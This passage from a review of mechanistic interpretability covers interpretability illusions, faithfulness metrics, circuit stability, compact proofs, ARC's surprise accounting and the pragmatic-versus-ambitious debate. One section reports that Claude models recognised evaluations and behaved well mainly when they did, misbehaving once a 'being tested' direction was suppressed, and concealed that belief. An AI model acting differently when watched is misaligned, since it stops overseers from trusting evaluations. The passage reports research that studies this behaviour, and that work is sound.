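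In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They point out that even unit 3 fails the test in the three-unit network. Raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of unit 3's direction is disconnected. Patching only the remaining part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

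They also criticise the experiments. In the name task, the 47% reduction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. In the factual task, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may represent only "give the other answer".

The objection to the three-unit example is correct, and Makelov and colleagues had already noted that its labels depend on the choice of coordinates. The criticism of the factual experiment is also fair, so the result is weak evidence about directions trained on many facts. But methods such as ROME change one fact at a time, so the warning about edits still applies. The result with random weights is the hardest to reconcile with the view that these directions reveal something about the network, because a random layer has learned nothing about names.

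A simple precaution is to compare a learned direction's effect with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) makes this comparison a central check. It also notes that even the residual-stream direction, which passed the other tests, had a larger effect than the whole activation. Some of that effect may come from the training that selected the direction.

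### Faithfulness scores depend on the method

Researchers often summarise the evidence for a circuit in a faithfulness score. For the name task, a common version is

faithfulness = 100 × (logit gap with only the circuit intact) / (logit gap in the full model),

where the gap is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. If the full model's gap is 3.5 and the circuit's is 2.8, the score is 80%.

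Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind such a score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- what to put in place of the removed activations
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
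- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Researchers compared seven earlier studies, including the work on ROME and on athletes' sports, and no two had made the same choices of method. When they retested published circuits, small changes in method often led to very different scores.

The Colosseum prompt shows why this can happen. Suppose a circuit carries only the landmark's location. If we replace the rest of the model's activations with those from "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", they still carry the information that the answer should be a country, so the circuit may do well. If we set them to zero instead, the circuit may fail because it has to supply that information too.

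The score also depends on the direction of the test. If we copy a circuit's correct activations into a corrupted run, components outside the circuit can use them to help produce the answer. If we instead corrupt everything outside the circuit, the correct information can only travel through the circuit. A score of 80% therefore means little without a description of the ablation, and scores from different studies are hard to compare.

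### Simplified models fail on new inputs

A simplification that looks faithful may hold only for the kind of input used to test it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict which bracket should close next in sequences with 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. The models' second attention layer compares vectors at different positions to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

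The researchers reduced these vectors to their four most important dimensions. On new sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The four dimensions captured rough properties, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but not the finer detail the original needed for harder cases.

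Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When the researchers made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more than ten deep.

The problem also appeared in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. When a word had already occurred in the code, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% in Java and 61% in other programming languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

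A likely reason is that a feature's share of the variation in the activations doesn't match its importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network still identified an easy feature perfectly when researchers kept only two dimensions, but it performed at chance on a hard feature until they kept at least four.

Researchers can avoid this problem for addition modulo 113 by checking all 12,769 inputs. With language models, the most they can do is test an explanation on inputs chosen to differ from the ones they used to develop it.

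### Several explanations for one network

Even if an explanation passes every test, a different explanation may pass them too. The clock and pizza accounts of modular addition were hard to tell apart by their logits, so researchers had to measure other parts of the network to choose between them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched systematically for rival explanations in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. For inputs x and y, XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, including "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x". These two algorithms have different intermediate values, so they are different claims about what happens inside the network.

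The researchers first looked for circuits that reproduce the network's answers and then interpreted their neurons. They found many circuits that made no errors, and several consistent interpretations of each circuit. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold their variables. Each algorithm achieved perfect interchange accuracy with more than one set of neurons.

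XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which leaves few swaps that could expose a wrong algorithm. A larger task allows many more swaps, but a larger network also has more places where a wrong algorithm might happen to fit. The result shows that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but it doesn't show how often explanations of language models have equally good rivals.

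Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps predict or control the network. Finding out which steps the network actually takes requires stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that agree.

### When the map does the computation

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about causal abstraction. To make a swap, a researcher needs a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. If this map can be as complex as we like, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions, so we would learn nothing about the network from a passed test.

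A simplified example shows how a complicated map can make a wrong explanation pass a test. Suppose the network that adds modulo 113 is given 100 and 50. Before the network adds them, the map could read both numbers from their embeddings, calculate their sum, 37, and treat it as a variable stored in the embeddings. To change the sum to 7, the map could keep the 100 and replace the embedding of 50 with the embedding of 20. The network would then answer 7, as predicted. The test would suggest that the embeddings already hold the sum, even though the map calculated it.

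Restricting the map to linear functions rules out this example, because computing the waves of the sum from the waves of the two numbers requires multiplying them. Most studies restrict the map this way because they assume that models store features as directions. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction needs some assumption about how models encode information. Without one, they see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

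It is reasonable to assume, though not certain, that language models store the variables they use in linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a variable non-linearly and using it. Small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, sometimes store information non-linearly.

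When the task is ordinary addition, even a linear map can let a network pass a test for a step it doesn't perform. If a vector holds a and b separately, as simple quantities, then the sum a + b is already a direction in that vector. In the three-number example, changing the sum from 3 to 10 along this direction turns 1 and 2 into 4.5 and 5.5, and the network answers 13. The network therefore passes the test for (a + b) + c even if it later adds all three numbers in one step. To show that it adds a and b first, a researcher also has to find the weights that combine them, as Yip and colleagues did for the MLP layer in modular addition.

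Another check, which Wu and colleagues insist on, is to train a map on many examples and test it on others. This catches maps that store answers but not maps that calculate them. A further check is to run the same search on a network with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did with their MLP layer. This shows how much of the success comes from the search itself.

### Whether circuits are stable

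A circuit can also change with the prompts used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. To compare two circuits, it divides the number of connections they share by the number in either one. Two circuits of 100 connections with 50 in common score 50/150, or about 0.33. Circuits from a widely used automatic method, EAP-IG, varied substantially between runs.

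Several groups tried to separate real structure from this noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and ran the circuit search on each one, in four models of different sizes. A modified method, CEAP, found more stable circuits that were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG. But different sentence templates for the same task activated different circuits. Some of the instability therefore seems to come from treating several mechanisms as one, and better estimates wouldn't remove that part.

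The researcher's choices add more variation. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search under many settings and sorts connections into a core, a group that depends on the settings, and noise. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices such as the type of ablation and the wording of the prompts, for one model and one task. The resulting circuits scored 0.27 on its measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The resulting circuits clearly contain information, but their functions agreed hardly more than chance would predict.

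Circuits can be much more stable, at least in some settings. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeated its search 40 times for each of 100 image categories, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.97 on average. The paper tested image models, so it's unclear whether the method would work as well for facts or sums in a language model.

A stable method could still find the same wrong circuit every time. Checking for this requires models whose mechanism is already known. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to that circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. The six circuits it examines include synthetic ones, built into a model by hand. The constructed networks that store facts could be used the same way, since their builders know which weights hold each fact and could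 check whether a search finds those weights.

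## Measuring how much an explanation explains

Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to an explanation that consists of the entire network, because that leaves nothing to replace. Jason Gross, an interpretability researcher with a background in software verification, raised this problem with Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. So a useful score has to reward simplicity as well as accuracy. Gross measures both with mathematical proofs, while others count bits of surprise or compare an explanation's predictions with random testing.

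### Short proofs of accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) grade an explanation of a network by how well it helps prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should lead to a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy.

It is possible to prove something about a network's accuracy without understanding how the network works. Running it on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most work, while stating that its accuracy is at least 0% takes no work but is useless. Between these extremes, checking half the inputs of a perfect network proves that it is at least 50% accurate. An explanation has to prove a higher minimum accuracy than this kind of partial checking does for the same amount of work.

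The test case was a transformer that outputs the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It had one layer with a single attention head, no MLP layer and a residual stream of 32 numbers. There are 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check every one. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The researchers studied one network closely and then confirmed that the others worked the same way. At the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. Given 12, 40, 7 and 39, the head puts roughly 77% of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 39, so it raises the logit of 40 the most.

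Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a bound from the weights, and a written argument shows that the bound holds for any weights in a network of this design. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions and ran them on all 151 networks. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained values | Guaranteed accuracy |
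|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

The unexplained values are the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. A proof that checks every input uses no structure, so its unexplained values form a complete lookup table, with 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

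A compact proof shortens the work of establishing what the network's weights do on every input, not the list of weights, which is already short at 8,320. Gross told Filan that this is why a one-line summary such as "it computes the maximum" isn't enough. The summary describes what the network does but gives no way to check that these weights do it.

### What each proof uses

The cubic proof relies only on the fact that the network gets its answer by attending to one token. Given this, the researchers could prove that if the network is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on inputs that mix them. If the last number is 39, for example, the input 12, 40, 7, 39 is covered by inputs made of 40, 39 and 12 and inputs made of 40, 39 and 7. The number of cases to check therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. The proof is about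 4 million times shorter than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

The sub-cubic proofs use the rest of the explanation. Attention rises steadily with a number's size and hardly depends on the last token, so a proof can treat all numbers well below the largest one as a single case and assume the worst case for them. It can also replace the table of attention scores with a single direction that represents size. These steps reduce the computation further, but each adds an error that the proof has to account for.

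The refinement missing from the last row of the table avoids adding together worst cases that can't occur at the same time. Suppose a logit is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same token. For one token the parts are −5 and 5, and for another they are 5 and −5. The sum is always 0, but adding the minimum of each part gives −10. Moving the second part's average for each token into the first part before taking the minimums gives the correct answer, 0. In the real networks, this refinement doubled the guaranteed accuracy. The proofs with and without it use the same explanation of how the network works, so the score also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof.

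There is some direct evidence that the bounds measure faithfulness. The attention scores depend almost entirely on the size direction, but more so in some networks than in others. Among proofs of the same type, which have similar lengths, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted this description more closely. Even in the clearest case, how closely they fitted it explained only 41% of the variation in the bounds.

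### Errors without structure

An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained part of a network with neutral or typical values, but a proof has to assume the values that would do the most damage. Even small unexplained parts therefore substantially weaken what can be proved.

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Removing the main direction from each leaves what looks like random noise, which in practice stays small when the matrices are multiplied. Slides on the project from the Topos Institute (2024) compare several ways of bounding the largest difference this noise makes within a row of the product. The exact value is about 1.8. Bounding the error one multiplication at a time takes much less computation, but it assumes that the errors always reinforce each other. The resulting bound is about 97, which is too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

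Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. Gross told Filan that essentially all the work in these proofs goes into error terms. He compared the problem to explaining how a person grows, where a complete proof would have to describe growth and also rule out every poison that could stop it.

The same difficulty explains why the error bounds that Yip and colleagues proved for the integral in modular addition were so much larger than the true errors. Non-linear steps such as ReLU make it worse, because a proof must account for how the noise could switch neurons on or off.

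Gross doesn't expect useful proofs about deployed language models to be much shorter than running the model on all the data. He is more hopeful about models retrained to suppress the noise and fit an explanation. Such a proof would apply to the altered model, which might be enough for a high-stakes use, but it wouldn't explain the original.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact proofs project, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but it's reasonable to expect this because the digits show no pattern that would favour any digit.

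ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. The person reasoning assumes by default that the parts of a network have no special relationship, and revises the estimate when someone points one out. For the network that finds the largest number, ARC estimated the likely effect of the errors instead of bounding their worst possible effect. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds.

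However, a heuristic explanation can be wrong. ARC gives the example of a neuron that detects curves in an image and feeds a second curve detector. If nobody has found another neuron that cancels the signal, it is reasonable to assume that none does, but that assumption has to be open to correction. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers in a language model routinely cancel some of what earlier layers add.

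### Counting surprise in a circuit

To measure how much a heuristic explanation explains, ARC proposes surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing one coin toss has a surprise of 1 bit, and guessing ten has 10. The first term measures the surprise of the things in the explanation that had to turn out right for no apparent reason. The second measures how surprising the behaviour still is once we know the explanation.

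ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The inputs feed two separate trees of AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise.

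The first observation is that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25 bits.

The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Where the eight inputs enter the circuit, exactly one of each pair of matching connections in the two trees has a NOT. On later connections, the two trees always match. Checking the 15 pairs of connections takes 1 bit each. If the AND and OR gates are still treated as random, this pattern gives the two inputs of the final gate a correlation of −0.125. This makes them slightly less likely to both be false, so the chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The remaining surprise falls to about 91.17 bits, but the explanation now takes 16, so the total is about 107.17 bits.

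Finally, wherever one tree has an AND, the other has an OR. Checking the seven pairs of gates takes 7 more bits. Together with the NOT pattern, this makes one tree the exact opposite of the other. In the smallest case, one tree is "x and y" and the other is "not x, or not y". One of the two trees is always true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total bits |
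|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row shows why partial explanations are easy to misjudge. The NOT pattern is real and essential to the full account, but on its own it saves less than a tenth of a bit, so a researcher who stopped there could reasonably think it unimportant.

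ARC knows that 23 bits is about the best possible total because its researchers built the circuit. They drew one tree at random, copied and negated it, and joined the two with an OR, so there should be no other structure to find. For a trained network, the total can be compared with the amount of optimisation that produced the network. If training had to pick out one candidate in 2⁴⁰ to reach the network's level of performance, that is 40 bits of optimisation. An explanation whose total surprise is at most 40 bits has then accounted for everything that training put into the network.

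### When a lookup table is good enough

According to ARC, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of how a network recalls facts if no other explanation has lower total surprise. An explanation that uses some general pattern is better if its total is lower.

Google DeepMind's study covers 1,500 athletes, each in one of three sports. A model that names the right sport for all of them has a surprise of about 2,377 bits. A table listing each athlete's sport takes exactly as many bits, so as an explanation it saves none.

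Names contain some hints, and a probe that used only the separate halves of each name was right about half the time. Suppose a rule picks the right sport for half the athletes and, when it is wrong, leaves the other two sports equally likely. The remaining surprise is 1.5 bits per athlete, or 2,250 bits in total. The rule saves 127 bits, so it beats the table only if it takes fewer than 127 bits to state. A few remarks about surnames might be short enough, but a probe with thousands of fitted weights probably wouldn't be worth its length unless it also worked for many more athletes.

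In a pure memorisation task, no rule is shorter than the lookup table, so the table is the better explanation, which agrees with Google DeepMind's argument. Modular addition does follow a rule, so a shorter explanation is possible. The table of sums modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, and an account based on rotation is better if it takes fewer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria rule out a bare table of outputs as an explanation, while surprise accounting is more lenient on this point. They favour compact proofs partly because a useful bound generally requires a causal account of how the network works. ARC's later work comes closer to their position by requiring explanations to predict performance from the network's structure.

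### A network with ten parameters

ARC tested these ideas on the very small networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection it published in January 2026. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters, and each was trained on a simple task. For ARC, explaining a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, deduced from the network's structure instead of from test cases.

The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which update a small set of neurons after reading each number. If h is the list of neuron values and x is the next number, the update is

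new h = ReLU(W_h · h + W_x · x),

and a final matrix turns the last h into one logit for each position.

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has ten parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which shows the method. After reading x₀ and x₁, its two neurons hold

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

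For 3 and 5, these are 2 and 0. The output matrix gives the first position a logit of 2 and the second a logit of −2, so the network correctly picks the first.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is right. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so there a₀ and a₁ must be almost equal. They match to within about 1 part in 2¹¹. The network is wrong only in the thin slivers between this line and the boundary where its own answer changes. These slivers contain about one input in 2π × 2¹¹ ≈ 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

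The surprise comes almost entirely from the explanation:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four weights in W_h is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation needed to find the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. It therefore considers the network fully understood, though it did not measure that optimisation separately.

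Checking every region works only for tiny networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the number of checks soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights. For the next network, which has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC believes it more or less understands this network too.

### The network with 432 parameters

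The next model ARC studied has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers identified what five of the individual neurons represent. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Neurons 7, 6 and 1 each hold a maximum minus the latest number. The maximum for neuron 7 covers all the numbers so far, while neuron 6 leaves out the second-latest and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest.

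Suppose the network has read 2, 9, 4 and 7. Neuron 7 then holds 9 − 7 = 2. Neuron 6 leaves out the 4 and also holds 2. Neuron 1 leaves out the 9, so its maximum is 7 and it holds 0. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and what remains is then the second-largest. (All these neuron values are approximate.)

ARC used this idea to build a more accurate network by hand. It has 22 neurons, calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out, and is 99% accurate. But the hand-built network doesn't explain the trained one. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built version. ARC also had no explanation of how the errors in its approximations combine. The five descriptions may all be right without explaining why the trained network is correct 95.3% of the time,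 rather than 80% or 99%.

Finding even approximate formulas for five neurons would be an impressive result by the standards of most work on language models. But ARC counts the explanation as incomplete because nobody can calculate the accuracy from it.

### Beating random sampling

Full understanding may be out of reach for this network, so ARC set an easier goal. It challenged other researchers to estimate the network's accuracy from its structure at least as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

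It is hard to estimate a network's accuracy more efficiently than by testing it on random inputs. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate from 10,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes 2,880 multiplications, so to beat testing, another method must get equally close with fewer than about 29 million multiplications. For the ten-parameter network, ARC's explanation easily beat testing, because a handful of operations gave a precision that would have taken tens of thousands of tests.

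A single estimate could also be close by luck, and someone who knew the answer could just write down 95.3%. ARC therefore suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the estimate's squared error over many altered networks.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimates. Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell from a network's structure, its outputs should average 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling gives an estimated average close to 1. A mechanistic estimate includes the 1s for those 100 inputs but keeps an average of 0 for all the others until someone finds a structural reason for the 1s.

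Sampling works well, but this caution matters for rare events. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, and testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see the disaster once. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability from a few million runs and multiply the three estimates.

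ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always at least match sampling if given suitable advice about the network's structure. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that the advice could simply contain the answer. To close this loophole, ARC requires good estimates for a whole family of randomly chosen questions about the same network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calls a related version of the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategies, without having them play.

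### Progress since the challenge

Several readers tried the challenge, but none appears to have met it. In a comment titled *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader reported that a simple formula fits four of the neurons with an R² of 0.992. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another reader found that the network makes no mistakes if every input except the two largest is set to zero, and that its neuron values follow a spiral as it reads the list. When asked to estimate accuracy from these findings, the second reader derived formulas for the network's final state but gave no estimate.

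ARC has since succeeded with a different kind of network. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating the average output of MLPs with random, untrained weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how averages, variances and correlations change from one layer to the next. For example, the average output of a single ReLU neuron with a standard normal input is exactly 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, and we can calculate this without running the neuron on any inputs. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, however, because ARC had not optimised the code.

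Random networks contain no facts or learned rules, so the result shows that the method can handle a lack of structure, which the compact proofs could not. Training creates specific relationships between neurons that the method would miss. In an overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of using such structure in an estimate. ARC then launched a contest to improve the method, again on random networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a round with 32-layer networks and total prizes of more than $150,000.

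### Choosing units and reading the result

The number of bits depends on what someone treats as surprising. In the circuit example, ARC counts 1 bit for each matching pair of gates because it assumes that gates are chosen at random. An engineer who often sees circuits with a negated copy of themselves might count 5 bits for the whole pattern instead of 22. The 40 bits for the ten-parameter network depend on similar choices, such as treating positive and negative weights as equally likely.

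A standard way to make such counts less arbitrary is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something on a fixed universal computer. Changing the computer changes this length by at most a constant, whatever is being described. The constant may hardly matter for an explanation of millions of bits, but it could exceed the total for one of 40 bits. Surprise accounting is therefore better for comparing explanations of the same network under the same assumptions than for showing that one of them is complete. In the circuit, the drop from 107 bits to 23 is large enough that most reasonable changes in the assumptions wouldn't eliminate it, but the drop from 107.25 to 107.17 isn't.

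The comparison with sampling avoids this problem because it measures error and computation directly. But it relies on the term "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. A method can also score well for uninteresting reasons. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC offers separate prizes for the contest entries that most improve understanding, and says it is less interested in methods that depend on finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models.

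A high score doesn't mean a person could follow the explanation, either. *Competing with sampling* predicts that explanations of real networks may be as large as the networks themselves and as hard for people to understand. An algorithm would read them and produce the estimates. Gross is more hopeful about proofs, and told Filan that people, or an automated translator, could learn which parts of a model matter from a sufficiently short proof. But a short proof can still be hard to read, and an explanation that is short compared with 16.8 million test runs may be far too long for anyone to hold in mind.

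## Whether full explanation is needed

An explanation as large as the network itself would take enormous effort to find, and researchers disagree about whether anyone needs one. Much of the disagreement depends on the question. Finding one activation that carries the information is enough to show that a model has recognised a test, but showing that nothing in the model will ever produce a certain behaviour requires accounting for the whole model.

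### The case for partial understanding

Neel Nanda has written that the failure to explain how Pythia looks up athletes' sports helped turn him away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had also turned away from that goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the field's useful results have all come from very incomplete knowledge of models.

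Nanda's team takes its main example from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represents being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. They could do this without knowing how the model recognises a test, but they needed to know that the subtraction had no other effect that mattered. Nanda's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

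The team also draws on its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features. It spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, but a lower error didn't show what they were good for. Trying them on practical tasks was more informative. The team had predicted that probes built from the features would generalise better to new kinds of input, but this was mostly false. The features did reveal things nobody had been looking for, such as the signals for known and unknown names. The team concludes that researchers should judge any explanation by what it lets them do or predict, though it still considers full reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several.

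Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Its long-term aim, which motivated the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, was to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what the models write.

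A tool from the same team shows that a partial reading of a model's activations can be useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions can be false, and the researchers checked these cases with other methods. The descriptions also don't explain how the model reached its belief.

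Rob Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda gives a rough target of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and relying on other safety methods for the rest. Whether that is enough depends on how the misses are distributed. A monitor that randomly misses a concept one time in ten will almost certainly catch it over twenty conversations, but more conversations won't help if the monitor always misses the same tenth of the concepts.

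### The case for a complete account

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer learns little from each value, and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once after switching to a proper debugger. Gao's main argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) is that someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future models will probably differ a great deal from current ones.

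An explanation of how a network does modular addition can be nearly complete and still miss an exception. If someone altered the network to give a wrong answer for one pair of numbers, rotation would still describe almost all of its behaviour. The network's accuracy would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points, and a test on 1,000 random pairs would miss the exception 92% of the time. Researchers can find it by checking all 12,769 pairs, but they can't check every possible input to a language model. To rule out exceptions in a language model, they need an explanation that shows there can't be any.

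A reader of Gao's essay objected that full understanding is unattainable because no person can hold all the detail in a large model. The reader argued that even a reliable answer to one narrow question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it, and that even approximate arguments are hard in practice because components can compensate for each other or push against the right answer. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it, because every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise.

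ARC's programme avoids part of the objection, because an algorithm would find and use the explanations and no person would have to hold them in mind. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, sets out two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume. The second is that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network. If both hold, an explanation of why a model answers truthfully in training could be used to predict whether it will still do so when it no longer believes it is being trained.

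Christiano thinks the first bet is very likely to succeed and the second is more likely to fail than succeed. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He regards ARC's work as a backup because he sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. His estimates are compatible with most researchers doing pragmatic work, which he also considers valuable.

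### Training a model to be readable

Another option is to train models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

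The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The researchers also chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand. Each took about a day's work.

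One circuit with nine connections closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is a strong example for Gao's side of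 the dispute, because researchers used the explanation to predict a failure before anyone had seen it. It also meets the pragmatic demand for a testable prediction.

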